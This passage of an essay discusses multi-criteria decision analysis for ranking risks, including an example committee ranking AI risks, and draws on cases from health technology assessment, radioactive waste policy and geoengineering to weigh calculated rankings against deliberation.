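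If the committee members accept the axioms and stand by their answers about trade-offs, the ranking follows from what they have already said. A member who still rejects the ranking should be able to name the score, weight or axiom that is wrong. This is a good argument against ignoring an inconvenient result, but it doesn't mean the result must always prevail. The axioms can show that two judgements conflict, but not which one to give up. For example, the manager was right to refuse to put a small testing programme ahead of a large one, and the error was in the committee's benefit scores.

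A fixed method also helps a committee treat similar cases alike. Members and their moods change, and a risk that comes up the week after a scandal may get more attention than the same risk a year later. Published weights make such differences easier to spot. They also help a supplier whose AI system fails a review to ask which score caused the failure and what evidence supports that score.

In health technology assessment (HTA), an agency advises a health service on which treatments to fund. Holmes (2026), in *Can MCDA Informed AI Improve Consistency in HTA Decisions*, tested how well a scoring tool could reproduce the decisions of a committee at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Holmes gave weights to clinical effectiveness, uncertainty, sustainability, equity and health need, then combined them with published data on cost-effectiveness. The tool's recommendations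 generally matched the committee's. When they did not, the public reports did not explain why, and changing the weights made little difference to the match.

Holmes concludes that the committee probably doesn't value the additional factors consistently, and that transparent weights would help. Cost-effectiveness may instead have settled most cases, so that the other weights rarely mattered. The conference abstract also gives no figures, and a high rate of agreement can be easy to achieve. If a committee approved 80 of 100 treatments, a tool that approved everything would match 80 of its decisions. Matching past decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were good.

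Calculation can also find plans that people have missed. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes a drug company with twelve development projects competing for money. A model compared the benefit and cost of every version of every project and found a plan that cost the same as the current one but had an expected net present value $1.37 billion higher. That figure is the model's estimate, not money the company later earned. The managers tried ranking by each of the three criteria alone, disliked what each ranking left out, and then adjusted the balanced plan to fit practical constraints.

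### Preferences that people construct

Roy doubted that an analysis could discover the right decision. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), he described three ways researchers have tried to give meaning to their results. Realists try to describe preferences that already exist. Researchers who start from axioms look for norms people should follow. Constructivists treat a model as a working hypothesis that can support a recommendation. Roy concluded that a true science of decisions would need the realists' assumptions, which had proved unusable in practice. He thought a science of helping people decide was still possible.

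Greco's *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding as art and science of reasoning about decision* quotes Roy, who compares models to a set of keys. A key may or may not open a particular lock, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. Greco adds that a decision-maker, unlike an electron in a physicist's model, can look at the model and may form new preferences after seeing its results.

This seems a fair description of the committee ranking AI risks. Few people have decided how many points of severity should offset ten points of likelihood before an analyst asks them. In the coffee-shop experiment, the weight people gave to location depended heavily on the method, which is hard to explain if they had fixed weights in mind.

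If the questions help to create the preferences, though, the analyst who chooses the questions has some control over the answer. Roy acknowledged that the validity of knowledge produced this way was an open problem. The approach based on axioms has the same problem, because it also needs answers to an analyst's questions. A committee can at least ask about the same trade-off in two ways and rely more on the answers that stay the same.

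### Good enough to agree on the next step

Phillips developed a practical version of this idea. *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) defines a requisite model as one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who own the problem build the model with a specialist. If a result makes them uneasy, they look for the reason and revise the model. They stop when testing it produces no new insights. A group that shares a blind spot could stop too soon, so Phillips wanted participants with varied views who would argue with one another while the specialist stayed neutral.

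His largest example is the British committee that had to recommend what to do with the country's radioactive waste. It began work in 2003, and a national survey produced opinions so varied that the members did not know how to use them. In 2005 they hired decision analysts, who helped them turn the survey into 26 criteria. Outside experts scored six ways of storing the waste and three of disposing of it deep underground. Members of the public, local governments, campaign groups and other stakeholders then supplied weights by comparing cards that each described a swing on one criterion.

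Deep disposal came out ahead with every group's weights, and it still led when the analysts replaced the agreed scores with ones chosen to favour a rival option. All nine members then agreed for the first time, including a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain who had said he would never allow deep disposal. He told Phillips he had changed his mind because all the other options were worse. The committee met once more, without the analysts, and wrote its recommendations. The government accepted deep disposal in October 2006, but nineteen years later nobody had chosen a site.

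The case is good evidence that a model can help people agree, though the account comes from an analyst whose university had formal links with the consulting firm. The case also doesn't clearly separate structuring a decision from making it. Phillips says an analyst should never tell a client what to do, but the model produced a clear winner, which seems to have persuaded the last opponent.

Another of his cases shows a weakness in this kind of agreement. A manufacturer's board had refused 11 times to replace a product that had nearly killed a user. Phillips built a decision tree in which the new product had a slightly higher expected value, 81.6 against 77.2. Three directors each disputed a different figure. The old product would have had the higher expected value only if all three figures were changed, and no director believed in all three changes, so the board approved the new product.

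Each director had a good reason to accept the result, but the board had a weaker one, because the old product was the better choice if all three were right about the figures they disputed. None of them had reached that conclusion individually. A committee ranking AI risks could make the same mistake if one member doubts the likelihood scores, another the severity scores and a third the weights. It should therefore test the objections together as well as one at a time.

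### Reporting several rankings

Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, objects to the pressure on experts to agree on one answer. In a 2010 article, he argues that people wrongly assume expert advice is most useful when it gives a single definitive interpretation. Even experts who admit uncertainty tend to reduce it to a measurable risk. Policymakers can then claim that their decision was "science-based", as if no alternative existed. Stirling wants experts to resist this simplification, so that decision-makers have to answer for their own choices.

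Multicriteria mapping, which he developed, puts this into practice. A researcher interviews each participant separately. Participants can add options to a common list, and they choose their own criteria. They give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on every criterion and explain what would make each score true. Once a participant has weighted the criteria, a computer shows the range of total scores for each option. The researcher compares the participants' results but does not combine them into one ranking.

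Bellamy, Chilvers, Vaughan and Lenton used the method in 2013 to assess geoengineering, meaning large-scale interventions in the climate. Earlier assessments had often compared geoengineering proposals only with one another. In their mapping study, experts and stakeholders also considered ways of cutting emissions, and the geoengineering proposals mostly ranked lower. The result therefore depended on the list of options as well as the weights. If the study had ranked only geoengineering proposals, one of them would still have come first, and readers might never have learned that most participants preferred something else.

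A small map of the running example shows what a single ranking can leave out. Suppose the committee has two members who both give severity twice the weight of irreversibility, but one gives likelihood a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.2. Their average weights are the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 that the committee has been using.

| Option | Total for the first member | Total for the second member | Total with average weights |
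|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 67.3 | 44.7 | 56 |
| B. Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 52.7 | 55.3 | 54 |
| C. Mass-casualty weapon | 46.0 | 82.0 | 64 |
| D. Biased hiring system | 58.0 | 46.0 | 52 |

The first member ranks the risks A, D, B, C, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. The published average ranking puts C first, A second and D last. Neither member has A second or D last, so the average matches neither member's view.

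The map also shows that the two members should discuss their weights. If C's likelihood score could be anywhere from 5 to 20, its total would run from 43 to 52 for the first member and from 81 to 84 for the second, so C would stay last for one and first for the other. Better evidence within that range would not resolve their disagreement about C.

With mapping, someone still has to set the budget, and a director who receives a dozen rankings can pick the most convenient one. Stirling would presumably reply that the director then has to defend that choice openly, whereas a single ranking would have hidden a similar choice in the analysts' assumptions. This is convincing if the director must publish a reason. Otherwise, several rankings may give the director more freedom without more accountability. A map can also make a poorly informed opinion look as respectable as a well-informed one, so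 somebody should check the scores against evidence even if all the weights are legitimate.

### Whose weights count

An organisation that does want one ranking has to combine its members' views. Kenneth Arrow proved in his impossibility theorem that if it knows only how each person ranks the options, no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (Keeney, 1975) avoids this by using the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order, but this requires somebody to compare those strengths between people. The two committee members may both use a scale from 0 to 100, but 100 may not stand for the same amount of concern for both.

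Giving members equal influence is therefore also a choice. If the first member were the chair and counted twice, A would lead C by 59.8 to 58.0. A committee with two security engineers and one lawyer creates a similar imbalance by accident, because averaging gives the engineers' outlook twice the influence of the lawyer's.

Adding up people's views also lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. *Governance of responsible research and innovation* (Paredes-Frigolett, Pyka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a case modelled on a British geoengineering project's decision about whether to go ahead with a field test. It calculates how well four options serve three stakeholders, using invented preferences and a formula in which losses count for more than equal gains.

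| Option | Research institution | Campaign group | Funding agency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with the test | −1.14 | −5.49 | −3.69 | −10.321 |
| Go back and assess wider impacts | −1.05 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −1.917 |
| Pause until more is known | −2.16 | −1.41 | −2.22 | −5.785 |
| Cancel the project | −2.80 | 1.03 | −0.14 | −1.914 |

Cancelling has the highest sum, by about 0.002, because the campaign group's gain makes up for the research institution's loss. Under a rule that protects whoever does worst, the best option is going back to assess wider impacts, where no stakeholder scores below −1.05. That option also has the highest sum if losses count 2.30 times as much as gains instead of 2.25. Nobody could defend a choice based on such a small difference, so the sum should not decide the matter here. Going back also ranks first or second for all three stakeholders, which the totals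 alone would not show.

Abandoning weights because they are too subjective for a group, as some people suggest, would not give everyone equal influence. In a meeting without a formal method, some people still have more influence than others, often because of their seniority or persistence, and nobody records it. The radioactive waste committee more sensibly ran the model with each group's weights. They all led to the same result, so the committee did not have to decide whose weights counted most.

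People may also disagree because they have different situations in mind. Phillips asked medical experts to weight the benefits and harms of the agents that make MRI scans clearer. They could not agree, because the weights depended on the patient. He suggested assuming a typical patient, but the experts objected that the result would not apply to many of their patients. They eventually described eight types of patient and agreed on weights for each. A company's divisions might likewise find it easier to agree on separate weights for customer-facing AI and internal tools than on a single set.

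### Ranking, discussing and revising

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure that combines calculation and discussion. Participants receive a short description of each risk, covering the same attributes in the same format. Each person first ranks the risks directly, then weights the attributes and sees the ranking those weights imply. If the two rankings differ, the person can revise the direct ranking or the weights. The participants then discuss the risks and produce a group ranking, after which each gives a final ranking in private.

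Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested the procedure in 2001 with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at a fictional school. The direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, for individuals and for groups. Groups also produced similar rankings to one another, even when they disagreed about how important the attributes were. Most participants were satisfied with the process and the result.

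Comparing a person's instinctive ranking with the one calculated from her weights is useful because either could be wrong. If a committee member ranks risk C first by instinct but it comes third under her weights, she may have overlooked its low likelihood or chosen the wrong weights. The private final ranking also lets members disagree without confronting the group.

The results may not carry over fully to AI. Schools have long records of bus accidents and injuries, so the participants could use fairly reliable descriptions of the risks. A description of C would have to rely on much weaker evidence, and people could agree on a ranking mainly because they had all read the same mistaken description. Participants' satisfaction is also a poor measure of a ranking's quality.

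### Three procedures in health care

Health agencies have argued about these choices for longer than AI committees have. *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* (Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of using a decision table.

| Procedure | What the committee does | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative deliberation | Discusses the table and makes an overall judgement | Can consider anything relevant to the case | Members may struggle with many criteria, and strong personalities may dominate |
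| Quantitative scoring | Calculates a ranking from scores and weights, then discusses it | Treats cases more consistently and makes the trade-offs visible | A faulty model may mislead the discussion |
| Decision rules | Discusses the table within agreed rules | Gives the discussion more structure without a total score | Researchers have hardly tested it |

A rule of the last type might limit what the health service pays for an extra year of healthy life, but allow a higher limit for very severe diseases. Baltussen and colleagues say the British and Dutch agencies use rules.

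The review covered 36 studies from 1990 to 2018. One was qualitative, 35 used scoring, and none used decision rules. Although the review treats discussion as essential, only 10 of the 35 scoring studies reported any. Discussion changed the order of the treatments in 3 of those 10. In the other 7, the participants may have agreed with the calculation or simply deferred to it, and the review does not show which.

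In 25 of the 35 models, at least one criterion counted the same thing twice. Another common fault was adding up criteria that depend on one another. A South Korean study of cancer drugs gave clinical benefit a weight of 22 per cent, so a drug that did nothing for patients could in principle score 78 out of 100. Most of the studies also scored cost as a criterion. Baltussen and colleagues object that participants can't judge how much weight cost deserves unless they know what else the money could buy.

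At a 2012 NICE meeting, most experts opposed weighting the extra criteria and wanted to keep the discussion flexible. Participants at a Dutch meeting in 2015 also insisted on discussion. Baltussen and colleagues suggest that the agencies rejected scoring because so many studies had left discussion out. That may be part of the reason, but the British experts objected to the weights themselves, so adding a discussion after the scoring would not have fully satisfied them.

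Baltussen and colleagues advise every agency to at least discuss an explicit table, and think scoring is most useful in particular circumstances, such as when Colombia's agency had to assess hundreds of treatments with very few staff in 2012 and 2013. A company with 300 AI tools to review could similarly use scores to decide which ones need a closer look, whereas a board considering four major risks has time to discuss each one. The paper's advice is the consensus of 23 specialists. Nobody has tested it by giving the same cases to committees that use each of the three procedures and comparing their decisions.

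### Tools for new technologies

Linkov, Bates and colleagues (2013), in *For nanotechnology decisions, use decision analysis*, treat sparse data as a reason to use a formal method rather than to distrust one. They argue that conventional risk analysis needs data that don't exist for many nanomaterials and leaves out useful qualitative information. Unaided judgement can't easily handle so many uncertainties and conflicting goals. Multi-criteria analysis can use whatever evidence there is. Combined with an analysis of the value of information, it can also show which further research would be most likely to change a decision.

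Nine years later, Mullins, Himly and colleagues (2022) reported in *(Re)Conceptualizing decision-making tools in a risk governance framework for emerging technologies* that European research projects had produced many such tools, and that many had fallen into disuse. Mullins and colleagues worry that users do not know the tools' technical flaws or the values built into them, and that a tool can strengthen whoever already has power. For example, a tool designed by manufacturers might include production costs but leave out the concerns of people who live near the factory.

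The disuse is weak evidence against multi-criteria analysis itself, because many of the abandoned tools used other methods, and some may have lapsed when their funding ended. Mullins and colleagues accept that working through a tool can help people reflect. Their objections apply more to a finished tool that somebody downloads than to a model that a committee builds for itself. In the classification of nanomaterials into risk classes, for example, the designers supplied most of the scores and fixed the class boundaries, so a company that used it to screen its products would inherit those choices.

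For AI, *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes using the weighted sum to make conflicts between values explicit without claiming to resolve them. It treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as limits that a system must respect before anyone adds up its scores. People then choose weights for the remaining comparison, look for the points where the answer changes, and make a reasoned judgement.

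The worked example compares two invented diagnostic systems. One scores 4 for accuracy and 2 each for privacy and fairness, while the other scores 3, 4 and 4. If *w* is the weight of accuracy, their totals are 2 + 2*w* and 4 − *w*, so the more accurate system scores higher only when *w* is above 0.67. Presenting the conflict this way is helpful because a hospital can ask whether accuracy matters that much in its emergency department, instead of arguing about whether it matters more than privacy in general.

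The threshold is less solid than it looks because the framework uses ordinal ratings. If the third level were worth 2.5 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.57, and the more accurate system would win at a weight of 0.60. In the example, its rival wins at that weight, and the paper calls the result robust despite warning of false precision. The example also lets accuracy make up for low privacy without setting a minimum level of privacy, although the framework calls for one.

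### Convenient answers and borrowed authority

Critics of decision aid worry that managers who receive structure but no answer will choose whatever they wanted from the start. One of Phillips's stories could illustrate this. In the early 1980s Robb Wilmot, the head of Britain's largest computer company, had £200 million to spend on alternatives to mainframes. After a group of colleagues had agreed on a model, Wilmot visited Phillips to try other judgements. When he disliked the result of one change, he went back to the original model and tried others, until he suddenly announced that he knew what to do. Phillips never found out what Wilmot had decided, but he considers the session a success.

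Wilmot may have been learning how his company's future depended on his assumptions, or looking for assumptions that supported his favourite plan, and the session would have looked much the same either way. A manager can reduce this doubt by writing down a provisional choice and the evidence that would change it before seeing any totals, and by keeping a record of every version of the model.

A method that gives a recommendation can be abused in the same way. A manager who wanted fraud to rank first could get that result by arguing for giving likelihood 130 swing-weighting points instead of 100. The published ranking would then look like a neutral calculation, which arguably makes it more misleading than an openly personal choice.

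Calculation can lend authority to a judgement in this way even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an executive cuts the budget for auditing the hiring system and explains that the model ranked it last. It ranked last because people gave it 45 for severity, perhaps without asking any rejected applicants, and chose to add up the scores. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, warned in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* that analysts' ethical responsibility grew with their influence, and that they could slip into improper advocacy.

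Defenders reply that a number is easier to challenge than an impression. An applicants' group can dispute a severity score of 45, but can do little with a statement that the board considered all relevant factors. Holmes had this difficulty with NICE, whose published reports did not explain why some decisions differed from the tool's. This defence holds only if the organisation publishes the scores, the weights and the reasons for them. An executive who quotes the ranking but keeps the rest confidential can invoke the authority of a calculation without answering questions about it.
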